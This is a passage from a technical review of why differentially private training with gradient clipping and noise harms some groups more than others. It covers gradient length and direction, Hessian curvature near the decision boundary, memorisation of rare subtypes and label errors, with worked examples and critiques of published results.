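Private training can affect groups unequally even when the training data contain the same number of people from each. In the Dutch census data, men and women are almost equally common, yet private training reduced accuracy about three times as much for men as for women. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the men's longer gradients, which clipping shortens more. Gradient length depends partly on the model's errors and partly on the data themselves, so it can differ between groups of the same size.

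### Why one group's gradients are longer

Tran and colleagues give a formula for a linear classifier, a model that adds up weighted features and converts the totals into probabilities. One example's gradient is

g = (Y − f) ⊗ X

Here X is the example's feature vector, f lists the model's probability for each class, and Y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of the first vector by every entry of the second. The gradient's length is therefore the length of the error Y − f times the length of the input X.

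Suppose an untrained model gives each of two classes a 50% chance. The error is then (0.5, −0.5), with length 0.71. A patient with features (3, 4), an input of length 5, produces a gradient of length 3.5. A patient with features (0.6, 0.8), an input of length 1, produces one of length 0.71. With C = 1, clipping cuts the first gradient to less than a third of its length and leaves the second unchanged. If training raises the probability the model gives the first patient's correct class to 90%, the length of that patient's gradient also falls to 0.71. So a long gradient can come from a large error or a long input, and clipping shortens it the same way in both cases.

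*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* calls a group confusable if its features closely resemble those of another group. Such a group can have as many examples as any other, but the model keeps making large errors on it, so its gradient norms stay high.

Input length depends on how engineers prepare the data. Tran and colleagues standardised every feature, as is common, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A person's input is then long if their values are far from the sample's average, and in a biased sample that average is close to the majority's. Suppose group B averages two standard deviations higher than group A on a blood measurement, with the same spread within each group. The table shows the typical size (root mean square) of the standardised value in each group.

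| Group B's share of the sample | Typical size, group B | Typical size, group A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.84 | 1.8 |
| 2% | 2.12 | 0.96 | 2.2 |

The patients are the same in every row. If all the features behaved like this one, cutting group B from half the sample to 2% would make its gradients 2.2 times as long as group A's for errors of the same size. Clipping would then shorten group B's gradients more than group A's, adding to the harm from having few records.

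The link between input norms and gradient norms also holds for a network with one hidden layer, where the first layer's part of the gradient grows with the input norm. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, Tran and colleagues found that inputs with larger norms tended to have larger gradients, though the link weakened as training went on and all the gradients shrank. When they standardised each group's inputs separately in another experiment, the gap in excess risk narrowed. This supports the idea that input norms matter, but standardising by group also removes real differences between the groups' averages, so the change in norms may not explain all of the narrowing. Standardising by group also requires knowing each person's group when the model makes a prediction.

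### What one private step costs a group

To connect gradient length to harm, Tran and colleagues compare one step of DP-SGD with one step of ordinary training from the same parameters. They approximate group a's loss after the private step as its loss after the ordinary step plus two extra terms:

R_clip = η g_a · (g − ḡ) + (η²/2) × (E[ḡ_B · H_a ḡ_B] − E[g_B · H_a g_B])

R_noise = (η²/2) × v × Tr(H_a)

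Here η is the learning rate, g_a is the group's average gradient, g is the average over the whole dataset, and ḡ is the same average with each example's gradient clipped. A subscript B means the average is over one batch, and v is the variance of the noise on each parameter. H_a is the Hessian of the group's loss, and its trace Tr(H_a) sums the curvature over all the parameters. The noise term therefore depends on the group only through this trace.

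The first part of R_clip matters most, and the curvature part was negligible in the experiments. A dot product such as g_a · g is large when the update goes in the direction the group needs, so g_a · (g − ḡ) measures how much of that progress clipping removes. R_clip is larger than R_noise when C is small and smaller when C is large.

In a simple example, a model has two parameters and its training data contains two groups of equal size. Every record in group A has the gradient (1, 0), every record in group B has (0, 5), and the clipping threshold C is 1. Clipping changes the average gradient from (0.5, 2.5) to (0.5, 0.5). Group A's progress, the dot product of its unclipped gradient with the average, stays at 0.5. Group B's falls from 12.5 to 2.5, a loss of four fifths, even though the groups are the same size.

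### A condition that small groups rarely meet

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees that clipping hurts group a more than group b. If the groups make up fractions p_a and p_b of the data, the condition is

‖g_a‖ × (p_a − p_a²/2) ≥ (5/2) × C + ‖g_b‖ × (1 + p_b + p_b²/2)

The proof assumes exactly two groups, a smooth convex loss, a small learning rate and batches large enough that their gradients vary little. The table gives the length that group a's average gradient must have at C = 0.1, the default in the paper's experiments.

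| Group a's share | Length group a's gradient needs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 times group b's, plus 0.5 |
| 50% | 4.3 times group b's, plus 0.7 |
| 10% | 24 times group b's, plus 2.6 |
| 2% | 124 times group b's, plus 12.6 |

The condition gets harder to meet as the group gets smaller, so it cannot explain why small groups tend to lose more. It is also hard to meet at any group size. In the two-parameter example, group B's gradient is five times as long as group A's and group B clearly loses more, but with C = 1 the condition would require it to be eleven times as long. At the parameters that minimise the overall loss, the two groups' average gradients cancel when weighted by each group's share of the data. A group with half the data then has a gradient as long as the other's, and a group with a tenth has one nine times as long. Both ratios are far below what the table requires, so the condition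 can hold only while the model is far from that minimum.

A group that fails the condition can still be harmed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for harm. Small groups tend to fail it because clipping a group's own gradients changes the overall average only in proportion to the group's share. An ordinary step from the same parameters would not have helped a tiny group much either. Ordinary training helps such a group only over many steps, as the majority's gradients shrink, and comparing single steps misses this.

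Tran and colleagues regard a group's share of the training data as a minor factor. They varied the relative sizes of two groups by subsampling three datasets and saw no noticeable change in gradient lengths or excess risk. Their training settings weaken this evidence. With C = 0.1 and their stated learning rate of 0.0001, the clipped gradients can move the parameters by at most 0.00001 per step, so moving them a distance of 1 would take at least 100,000 steps. Models that learn this slowly may never reach the stage at which a larger share would have helped. In the Dutch census data, by contrast, removing two thirds of the women greatly increased the women's loss.

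### How the majority sets the clipping bound

The condition takes C as given, but engineers choose C by looking at gradients that usually come mostly from the majority. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. A group with 2% of the data barely affects that median. If all of its gradients are longer than the median, clipping shortens every one of them but only about half of the majority's.

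Choosing C more carefully can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues describe a result by Amin and colleagues on balancing clipping error against noise error. The best bound leaves a fraction of about 1/(bε) of the values above it, where b is the batch size and ε is the privacy budget for the step. For a batch of 250 and ε = 0.1, that is 4% of the batch, or ten records. The best bound does not depend on how far those ten exceed it.

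In the hospital's biased sample, a batch of 250 holds about five records from group B. If group B has the longest gradients, the bound that minimises the total error clips all five. In a representative sample, the batch holds fifty, and the best bound clips only ten of them. Five records contribute too little to the total error to raise the bound.

### Length and direction

Clipping can shorten the average gradient and change its direction. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) separates these two effects and argues that the change in direction causes most of the disparity between groups.

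In the two-parameter example, clipping changes the average from (0.5, 2.5) to (0.5, 0.5). Its length falls from 2.55 to 0.71, and its direction turns by 34 degrees towards what group A needs. A learning rate 3.6 times as high would restore the length, but the resulting update of (1.8, 1.8) would give group A more than three times its original progress and group B only 72% of its own. Clipping can therefore lead the model to different parameters, as well as slow training down. In the earlier spam example, clipping lowered the predicted probability from 3% to 0.3%, and no learning rate would restore it to 3%.

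To test this, Esipova and colleagues trained models without added noise on handwritten digits that included few 8s. One run kept the length of each clipped update but gave it the direction of the unclipped one, so it had only the length error. The other run kept the clipped update's direction and gave it the unclipped update's length.

| Error in the updates | Accuracy on 2 | Accuracy on 8 | Loss on 2 | Loss on 8 |
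|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% | 0.076 | 0.518 |

The direction error widened the gap between the digits from 5.5 points to 12.7. Every run in the test had at least one of the two errors. The non-private model in the main experiments correctly classified only 84.3% of the 8s, fewer than the run with the length error, so the settings probably differed. The table therefore shows which error was worse but not how much harm either did.

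The errors in length and direction cannot be fully separated, as Esipova and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-parameter example, group B loses 10 units of progress. If the update is shortened first and then turned, 9.0 of those units are due to length and 1.0 to direction. If it is turned first, the split is 6.5 and 3.5. Length accounts for most of the loss in this single step in either order, so the argument for the importance of direction depends on its effects over a whole training run.

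They also derive a condition for direction error to hurt one group more than another. It compares the angle between each group's average gradient and the update before and after clipping, and holds when clipping turns the update away from one group's gradient by enough more than from the other's. In the two-parameter example, it correctly identifies group B as the group hurt more. On census data with equal numbers of men and women, they found that the bound from Tran and colleagues' proof was negative at every step checked, although clipping did hurt one group more. Their own bound for direction error closely followed the real difference, but its proof does not guarantee this agreement because it assumes a convex loss, which their network did not have.

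Direction error better explains why small groups fare worse. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) describes how minority groups often have longer gradients, which clipping shrinks more, turning the average gradient towards the majority. Having a small share of the training data contributes to this indirectly, because the model fits rare examples badly and their gradients stay longer.

The other evidence comes from a training method, adapted by Esipova and colleagues, that multiplies nearly all gradients by the same factor and so leaves the direction of the average almost unchanged. It increased the errors from length and noise but almost eliminated the error in direction, and the gaps between groups shrank. On the digits, accuracy on the 8s was 65.5%, compared with 26.3% for DP-SGD.

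Part of that improvement may be due to a weak baseline. Their DP-SGD run used the same learning rate, clipping bound and noise multiplier as Xu and colleagues' replication, where raising C to 5 was enough to lift accuracy on the 8s from 25% to 82%. The new method also used a learning rate ten times as high as the DP-SGD run. When Demelius and colleagues tuned each method separately, the new one significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of six datasets. Direction error probably does cause uneven harm, but the evidence that it is the main cause is weaker than the original results suggest.

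### Strong and weak features

The discussion so far has considered a gradient's length and direction, but not which part of it carries useful information. Xu and Chen address this in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* by analysing a small image network on artificial data. Each example has two patches. One contains a pattern that identifies the class, and the length of that pattern is the feature's strength, s. The other contains random values unrelated to the class. If it has d values with standard deviation σ_p, its typical length is r = σ_p√d, called the irrelevant variation here. Each of the two classes has a common pattern and a rare one, so the data have four subgroups.

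Xu and Chen bound the test loss of each subgroup. The part of the bound due to privacy noise is inversely proportional to three quantities:

1. the subgroup's share of the data, γ;
2. the feature-to-noise ratio, s/σ_n, where σ_n is the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter;
3. the clipping factor, C/(s + r), which is smaller when the examples have longer inputs.

Multiplying the three and collecting everything that is the same for all subgroups into a constant gives

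privacy error ≈ constant × (1/γ) × (1 + r/s)

A subgroup does badly if it is rare or if its feature is weak compared with the irrelevant variation. Making the feature stronger helps only up to a point, because the last factor cannot fall below 1. When s is much smaller than r, halving the feature's strength nearly doubles the error.

Their synthetic experiment used 450 training examples, with d = 100 and σ_p = 0.2, so r = 2. The table applies the formula to the experiment's four subgroups and gives each factor relative to that of the best-placed subgroup.

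| Feature strength | Share | Factor from share | Factor from features | Privacy error, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 22% | 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 4 | 3.3 | 13 |

The worst subgroup's term is about 13 times the best subgroup's. Its smaller share accounts for a factor of 4 and its weaker feature for a factor of 3.3, so the two matter about equally in this setting. Raising its share to 44% would still leave its term 3.3 times the best subgroup's.

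The worst subgroup's initial error also shrinks more slowly, at a rate proportional to γs²/(s + r), which is about 107 times lower than for the best subgroup.

In the experiment, the subgroups with stronger features had lower test loss, and the differences grew as Xu and Chen added more noise. This matches the order the theory predicts but does not test the factor of 13. Feature strength and subgroup share fell together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The formula is also an upper bound with unspecified constants. Their lower bound on the expected loss has a privacy term proportional to 1/(γs²), which would make the worst subgroup's term 256 times the best one's. The theory requires features much stronger than the random variation in each value (σ_p), and the weakest feature, at 0.5, is only 2.5 times σ_p.

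Xu and Chen looked for the same effect in real images by adding a border around each picture and shrinking it back to its original size, so that the object took up less of the picture. At ε = 3, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97% with no border to 95% when the border took up half the picture and 86% when it took up three quarters. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 58% to 51% and then 46%. Shrinking an object also removes detail, which would hurt a non-private model too, and they report no non-private results for comparison. A vision transformer, a different type of network, lost only 2 percentage points on the digits with the largest border.

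### When a long input helps

The two theories seem to disagree. Tran and colleagues conclude that groups with larger input norms suffer more, but in Xu and Chen's data the subgroup with the largest input norm does best. The input norm there is √(s² + r²), which is 4.5 for the best subgroup and 2.1 for the worst.

Two groups with the same input length can have different privacy errors because length combines the useful signal with irrelevant variation. Suppose two groups have equal shares of the training data. The first has signal strength s = 4 and irrelevant variation r = 2, and the second has s = 2 and r = 4. Both have inputs of length about 4.5, but the factor 1 + r/s is 1.5 for the first group and 3 for the second, so the second group's privacy error is twice as large. Clipping shortens both groups' gradients, but a larger part of the first group's clipped gradient is useful.

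Long inputs are therefore a warning sign when their length comes from variation that doesn't help the model predict. This may be common in the tabular data that Tran and colleagues used, because standardising gives every feature the same variance, informative or not. A person with unusual values on many features then has a long input even if those features don't help prediction.

The theories also use different measures of loss. Tran and colleagues study excess risk, the loss that privacy adds, while Xu and Chen bound the private model's total loss. A group with a strong feature can have a low total loss under privacy and still have a higher excess risk than another group, if its loss without privacy would have been even lower.

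Rescaling every input to the same length would be one way to tell the explanations apart. It would remove the differences in input length that Tran and colleagues point to, but it would shrink a long input's signal and its irrelevant variation by the same factor, so r/s and therefore Xu and Chen's privacy error would stay the same. If a gap remained after rescaling, weak features would be a more likely cause than long inputs.

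## Closeness to the decision boundary and rare subtypes

Clipping does the most harm to examples with large gradients, and noise to examples that the model classifies with little confidence. A group with many low-confidence examples can therefore lose more accuracy than another group of the same size.

A linear model can predict illness by multiplying a patient's features by weights, adding up the results and checking whether the total, called the score, is above zero. The decision boundary is the set of possible patients with a score of exactly zero. If each weight has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score of a patient whose feature vector has length 5 shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. A patient with a score of 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% probability of illness, then gets a different prediction about 34% of the time. For a patient with a score of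 2, or an 88% probability, the prediction changes about once in 30,000 times.

These flips reduce accuracy less than their number suggests. If the model's probabilities are accurate, its predictions for patients at 55% were already wrong 45% of the time, so flipping a third of them lowers accuracy by only about 3.4 points. The largest loss, about 4 points, occurs at a score of about 0.4. For patients right next to the boundary, the main harm is that their diagnosis depends on chance.

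### The curvature of a group's loss

Tran and colleagues analyse this harm for output perturbation, with noise of variance v on each final parameter.

1. Near the non-private parameters, a group's loss is roughly its value there plus a slope term and a curvature term.
2. The noise pushes each parameter up as often as down, so the slope term averages to zero.
3. The noise on one parameter is independent of the noise on any other, so only the curvature along each separate parameter survives the averaging. These curvatures add up to the Hessian trace, Tr(H_a).

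The group's excess risk is therefore about (v/2) × Tr(H_a), and its excess risk gap is

ξ_a ≈ (v/2) × |Tr(H_a) − Tr(H)|

where H is the Hessian for the whole dataset. This is the same trace as in the noise term for one step of DP-SGD.

With the hospital's 50,000 records, λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, v is about 0.0006. Privacy raises the loss by about 0.0014 for a group with a trace of 5 and by about 0.00006 for a group with a trace of 0.2. With 5,000 records, v is 100 times as large, and the increases are about 0.14 and 0.006. For comparison, a model that only guesses has a loss of 0.69. Curvature therefore matters mostly when the dataset is small or the privacy budget is strict.

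Tran and colleagues write H_a as the Hessian of the sum of losses over the group's examples, but the formula should use the Hessian of the mean loss. Their proof expands the average loss, and their results for specific models also use averages. With a sum, group A's trace in the hospital's sample would be 49 times group B's even if the two groups had identical patients, and larger groups would almost always appear to lose more.

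Their result for linear models with squared-error loss contains a similar slip. The trace in this case depends only on the inputs, through their average squared length, but they conclude that privacy affects two groups equally if the groups' average input lengths match. Suppose every input in one group has length 2, and the other group is split evenly between lengths 1 and 3. Both averages are 2, but the mean squares are 4 and 5, so the second group's excess risk is 25% higher.

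### Confidence and input length

For a linear classifier with one set of weights per class, the trace for a single example x is

Tr(H_x) = (1 − Σ f_k²) × ‖x‖²

where f_k is the predicted probability of class k. The Hessian is a product of two matrices, one built from the probabilities and one from the features, and the trace of this kind of product is the product of the two traces. The table gives the probability factor for a model with two classes.

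| Probability of the likelier class | 1 − Σ f_k² | Relative to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 25 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 19 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 1 |

For inputs of the same length, noise raises the expected loss about 25 times as much for a patient on the decision boundary as for one the model classifies with 99% confidence.

The formula does not use the true label, so a patient whom the model confidently misdiagnoses has the same small trace as one it confidently diagnoses correctly. The misdiagnosed patient's gradient, however, is about 100 times as long. Clipping would shorten that gradient, so clipping and noise can harm different members of the same group.

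Doubling all of a patient's features quadruples ‖x‖² but also doubles the score, which raises the model's confidence. If confidence was 60%, it rises to 69%, and the trace grows about 3.5 times. If it was 90%, it rises to almost 99%, and the trace falls by nearly half. Long inputs therefore raise the loss mainly for people whose predictions are uncertain. Longer inputs don't make flips more likely in this model, because the score and its noise grow by the same factor.

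Tran and colleagues treat the probability factor as a measure of closeness to the boundary, and prove that it is largest when every class is equally likely and zero when the model is certain. This interpretation works with two classes. With more classes it can fail, because the factor measures the model's overall uncertainty, which can differ from the distance to the nearest boundary. With ten classes, an example split 50–50 between two of them is exactly on a boundary and has a factor of 0.5. If an example instead has 55% for one class and 5% for each of the other nine, its prediction is much harder to flip, but its factor is higher, at 0.675.

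In a network with one hidden layer, the trace splits into two parts. The output layer's part contains the same probability factor, multiplied by the squared activity of the hidden units. The first layer's part grows with ‖x‖².

### What the measurements support

Tran and colleagues tested the formula using logistic regression with output perturbation, with ε from 0.005 to 0.5 and 100 runs per setting. Groups with larger Hessian traces tended to have larger excess risk, and the link weakened as ε rose and the noise shrank. They plot the correlations but don't report coefficients. Each dataset has only two groups, so any one dataset would show the predicted order half the time by chance, and the evidence comes from the order repeating across datasets.

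The penalty was strong (λ = 1) and pulled predicted probabilities towards 50%. This put everyone fairly close to the decision boundary, so the differences between groups probably came more from input length than from distance to it.

They also found that, in a neural network, the trace was larger for individual inputs that had large norms or were close to the boundary. This is weaker evidence because the formulas for the trace already include both quantities.

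The DP-SGD experiments provide little evidence about the effect of noise. With a noise multiplier of 5 and the very low learning rate mentioned earlier, the formula predicts that noise adds a total of about 0.0001 to the loss of a group with a trace of 10 over 10,000 steps. Any noticeable gap in those runs must have come almost entirely from clipping.

Distance to the boundary also predicts harm from a model change unrelated to DP. *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference* (2024) studies networks in which some nonlinear functions are replaced with linear ones so that running the network on encrypted data takes fewer resources. Majority groups tended to be far from the boundary and had high accuracy, while minority groups were closer. This supports the idea that examples near the boundary are fragile whenever something disturbs the model, but it doesn't show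 how much of the harm from DP-SGD comes from distance.

### Data, model or both

Distance to the decision boundary depends on the model as well as the data, so the same patient can be close to one model's boundary and far from another's. Fioretto and colleagues, though, list it as a property of the training data, separate from the characteristics of the model.

A group's closeness to the decision boundary comes partly from the population. If half the people with a certain set of symptoms are ill, an accurate model will give each of them a 50% probability of illness, however much data it has. A group whose recorded features carry less information about the diagnosis will have a larger share of its people near the boundary of any good model. Training on a biased sample can add to this, because the model may place the boundary to suit the majority.

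The rest comes from choices about the model. Stronger regularisation moves everyone's predicted probability towards 50%. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the boundary in place, but raises a 60% prediction to 98% and cuts the probability factor from 0.48 to 0.03. The Hessian trace can therefore change greatly while the geometric distance stays the same.

Researchers estimate closeness to the decision boundary in different ways. Tran and colleagues use predicted probabilities, and Mangold and colleagues use the confidence margin to bound how much privacy can change a gap between groups. In a linear model, the geometric distance is the absolute score divided by the length of the weight vector. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers search for the smallest change to the input that changes the prediction. All of these methods need a trained model. If a hospital published group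 averages from a non-private model, it would reveal information that its privacy guarantee doesn't cover.

The hospital's choice of patients to measure matters because a large non-private network can fit its training data almost perfectly. It then gives the correct label a probability close to 100% on nearly every training example, including the strangest. These examples have Hessian traces close to zero, so the formula predicts that noise will barely affect them. But the network gets some of them right only because it memorised them, and private training may never learn those examples. The formula describes small disturbances around a finished model, so it misses this loss of accuracy.

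### Why good accuracy can require memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why memorising rare examples can improve predictions on new examples. Feldman models each class as a mixture of subtypes, such as species, poses and backgrounds in photographs of birds. A few subtypes are common and very many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail.

Suppose one of the hospital's 50,000 records comes from a patient with an unusual form of a disease. If the form affects one person in 50,000, learning the right diagnosis from that record will help about one future patient in 50,000. If it affects one in five million, learning it will almost never help. One record isn't enough to determine how common the form is. Many unusual forms are common enough to be worth learning, but a model can learn them only by memorising the much rarer ones too.

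Feldman counts an example's label as memorised if the model predicts it correctly when the example is in the training data but usually fails when it is not. He proves that a learner's error exceeds the best possible error by at least τ₁ times the number of one-off examples it gets wrong. A one-off example is the only one of its subtype in the sample, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of such a subtype.

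To illustrate the size of this effect, he takes 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subtypes, with the i-th most common subtype having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their subtype, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten equally likely labels, a learner that guessed the labels of all these examples would be about 7 points less accurate than the best learner, which has an error of about 15%.

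Differential privacy limits this memorisation directly. At ε = 1, adding a record can raise the chance that the model predicts its label correctly from 10% to at most about 27%. At ε = 8, the limit is above 99.9%, so the definition alone no longer prevents memorisation. If private models still fail on rare examples at budgets this large, the clipping and noise in DP-SGD are the cause.

### The slanted "1"

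*Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?*, a 2022 interactive article from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, gives an example from the standard collection of handwritten digits. A few of the 1s slant to the left. They are no harder to classify than other 1s, but a private model has trouble learning them because there are so few. Accuracy on the class "1" can be high while accuracy on left-slanted 1s is low, and an audit by class would miss the problem.

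In a controlled experiment, Google PAIR trained simple models to tell 1s from 7s and rotated some of the digits by 90 degrees to stand in for a small subgroup. With no rotated digits in training, no model classified them better than chance. When 5% were rotated, only models with a lot of data and weak privacy learned to classify them. At 10% or 20%, models with stricter privacy could learn them from the same amount of data.

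The article explains the uneven loss of accuracy by diminishing returns, because each extra example improves accuracy less than the one before. The model has many more upright digits than it needs, but it may have only just enough rotated ones. Private training acts like training on less data, so it reduces accuracy more on the rotated digits.

This helps explain why a group's total size can be a poor predictor of its losses. If group B's 1,000 records cover 200 different presentations of a disease, each appears five times on average. A representative sample would have about fifty of each.

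### What the theorem on rare subtypes proves

Sanyal, Hu and Yang connect the long tail to fairness in *How unfair is private learning?*. They model a population with a limited number of common subtypes and N rare subtypes that together make up a share p of the population. They measure unfairness as error on the rare subtypes minus overall error.

Their simplest theorem applies when ε is below about 1.1 and δ is below 0.01. It assumes that the algorithm never errs on a subtype that appears more than once in the training data, and that no label has more than a 10% chance of being right for a rare subtype before training. Under these assumptions, for any target error up to 2.5%, there is a population on which the overall error stays below the target while the error on rare subtypes is at least 50 percentage points higher.

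One of the theorem's two weaknesses is that no private algorithm can meet its assumption about repeated subtypes at these privacy budgets. Suppose a subtype appears twice in the training data, and a model trained with ε = 1.1 and δ = 0.01 always predicts its label correctly. If both labels change and the model is retrained, it must still predict the old label, which is now wrong, at least 10% of the time.

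The other weakness is that the proof uses ten rare subtypes for every training example. Even if rare subtypes make up 26% of the population, the largest share in the proof, about 97% of them never appear in the sample. A non-private model that memorised its training data would also misclassify most of these unseen subtypes. With ten equally likely labels, its error on rare subtypes would be about 65 points higher than its overall error. Most of the 50-point gap would therefore exist without privacy.

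A more general theorem avoids the impossible assumption by allowing occasional mistakes on subtypes that appear often. It assumes that the label of one subtype gives no information about the label of another. Its central step is a lemma about subtypes that appear at most s₀ times, where s₀ is the smaller of (ln 2)/ε and ln(1/(2δ)), rounded down. When δ is negligible, the argument is as follows.

1. Take two datasets that are identical except that every example of one subtype has a different label.
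2. With at most (ln 2)/ε examples of the subtype, the change can alter any probability by at most a factor of 2.
3. If the model predicts the old label correctly with probability r on one dataset, it still predicts that label with probability at least r/2 on the other, where it is wrong.
4. The model therefore can't be right more than two thirds of the time on both datasets.

Averaged over possible labels, the model misclassifies the subtype with probability greater than (1 − M)/3, where M is the prior probability of the most likely label. This lower bound is 1/6 for two equally likely labels and 0.3 for ten.

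The lemma applies only to subtypes with very few examples. At ε = 0.1 it covers subtypes that appear up to six times, and at ε = 1 it covers only those that never appear. With δ = 0.00001, the limit is ten appearances no matter how small ε is. The theorem also requires rare subtypes to appear once or less on average, so at least 37% of them are missing from the sample. For two equally likely labels and a rare share of 20%, the largest gap it guarantees is 13 points.

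The harm can extend well beyond what the lemma shows. Sanyal and colleagues describe an algorithm that flips each training label with probability 47.5% and takes a majority vote for each subtype, which satisfies ε = 0.1. It mislabels a subtype with five examples about 45% of the time, and even one with 1,000 examples about 6% of the time. Other private algorithms may do better.

They also prove that extremely strict privacy can limit the gap, because the model then fails on common subtypes too.

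### Experiments with rare subtypes

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data made of many small clusters, each with a random label. As the number of rare clusters per training example rose, accuracy on them fell while overall accuracy barely changed, and the effect was strongest at small ε. With the number of clusters fixed, the gap between overall and rare-cluster accuracy was small under the strictest privacy, where overall accuracy was only about 60%. The gap grew as looser privacy made the model more accurate, then shrank as privacy loosened further.

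On CelebA, they trained a ResNet-50 to predict sex. They divided the images into up to 2,048 subtypes using 11 other attributes, such as eyeglasses and wavy hair. A subtype counted as rare if it had fewer than 40 test images. Stricter privacy consistently widened the accuracy gap between rare subtypes and the dataset as a whole, while overall accuracy stayed high. The worst gap shrank when they raised the cutoff to include larger subtypes.

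The training set is eight times the size of the test set, so a subtype with 39 test images would have about 300 training images, far more than the theorem covers. The earlier rough calculation for DP-SGD, in which a group's signal relative to the noise grows with ε times its number of examples, better explains harm at this size.

Rarity does not fully explain the gap either. When Sanyal and colleagues divided CelebA using 11 different attributes, the subtype sizes had almost the same distribution as before, but private training no longer caused a large gap. The rare subtypes in the two divisions may differ in how close they are to the decision boundary, or in how much the model can learn about them from common subtypes. Measuring the distances to the boundary in both divisions would directly test the first possibility.

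They also found a wider gap under stricter privacy on CIFAR-10, once the model was accurate enough to be useful. But there they defined rare test images as those whose predictions depend heavily on memorising individual unusual training images, so a method that prevents memorisation is very likely to do badly on them.

### Weak shared features and pretraining

In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse a two-layer network whose inputs contain a clear signal shared within each class and a more variable pattern that also differs between classes. A non-private network can classify correctly by learning the signal or by memorising the variable pattern. Privacy noise raises their error bound much more for memorising than for learning the signal. They infer that DP harms long-tailed examples more,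 but they are comparing upper bounds, which may not rise at the same rate as the actual errors.

Their synthetic experiments support the inference. Without privacy, the network was accurate even when the signal was almost absent, if the variable patterns differed enough between classes. With privacy, it was nearly as accurate as possible when the signal was strong, but much worse when the signal was weak, no matter how much the patterns differed.

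They then trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, and ranked test images by how much each added to the variation within its class. Non-private accuracy was nearly the same across the ranking, while private accuracy was clearly lower for the most unusual images.

Slow training may have enlarged this difference. With a learning rate of 0.002, a clipping bound of 1 and 20 epochs, the clipped gradients could move the digit model's parameters less than a tenth as far as in Xu and colleagues' replication of the digit experiment. The updates in that replication were already too small.

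Zhang and colleagues also started their networks from random parameters. Feldman's argument and the theorem on rare subtypes both assume that the model cannot infer a rare example's label from the rest of the data. A network pretrained on a large public collection may already represent a left-slanted 1 much like an upright one, so it could learn to label the slanted 1s mostly from the common ones. The chest X-ray results are consistent with this, since pretraining on other X-rays gave the best private accuracy for the worst-served group. Pretraining is less likely to help with a subtype that is also missing from the public collection, and a group that is rare in the hospital's records may well be rare in that collection too.

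## Noisy, low-quality and shifted samples

Two groups can have the same number of records and equally long inputs, but one can still have worse data, such as more wrong diagnoses, poorer images or more missing test results. Private training might widen the resulting gap between them, because errors weaken the signal from a group's examples without changing the noise added for privacy. No published experiment appears to have varied the error rate in one group's labels or features while training with differential privacy, so the evidence for this hypothesis is indirect.

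### Wrong labels in one group

Suppose a symptom occurs only in group B and everyone who has it is ill, but a fifth of their records wrongly list them as healthy. The model has one weight for the symptom, the norm of each record's gradient is ten times the model's error on that record, and the clipping threshold C is 1.

1. Early in training, the model gives these patients a 50% chance of illness. Every gradient has length 5, and clipping cuts it to 1. In ten records, eight pull the prediction up and two pull it down, so the net pull is 6 instead of 10.
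2. Without clipping, the prediction settles at 80%. The eight correct records then have errors of 0.2 and the two wrong ones have errors of 0.8, so they balance.
3. With clipping, 80% is no longer a balance, because the gradients there have lengths of 2 and 8 and clipping cuts both to 1. The prediction keeps rising to 97.5%, where eight gradients of length 0.25 balance two of length 1.

Clipping therefore moves the prediction towards the most common label, which here corrects the errors. In the earlier spam example, it pushed the predicted chance of spam far below the true rate, because clipping treats wrong labels and rare but correct labels alike.

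Experiments without privacy support the view that clipping can help when labels are noisy. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) studies clipping in a training method that estimates gradients from changes in the loss. Clipping affected mislabelled examples far more often than correctly labelled ones and made training more robust to label errors, until half of the labels were wrong. Beyond that point, clipping worked against the correctly labelled examples.

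A small group can exceed that threshold even when few labels in the whole dataset are wrong. If 60% of group B's labels are wrong and group B is 2% of the data, those errors add only 1.2 percentage points to the overall label error rate. In the one-weight example, the model would then give ill patients a 40% chance of illness without clipping and about 7% with it. Both models classify these patients as healthy, but the clipped model is much more confident.

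Private language models show the same overconfidence. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (2022) randomized a large share of the training labels in a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained with DP-SGD were close to 100% confident even where the best possible model could be at most 60% confident. The random labels were spread evenly across the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect differs between groups.

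It is less clear whether label errors widen the added gap, as opposed to the total gap. Raising group B's error rate from 20% to 40% cuts the net pull early in training to a third, so the group needs three times as many records to keep the same margin over the privacy noise. But label errors also make the sample less reliable, so even a non-private analyst would need 13.5 times as many records to identify the right label with the same statistical certainty. Most of the harm from label errors could therefore occur even without privacy.

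Even without differential privacy, models can be more sensitive to label errors in a minority group. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) reports tests of training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, using a version of CIFAR-10 with a 30% minority group. Calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match real frequencies, held up for the majority until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but worsened for the minority even at low error rates.

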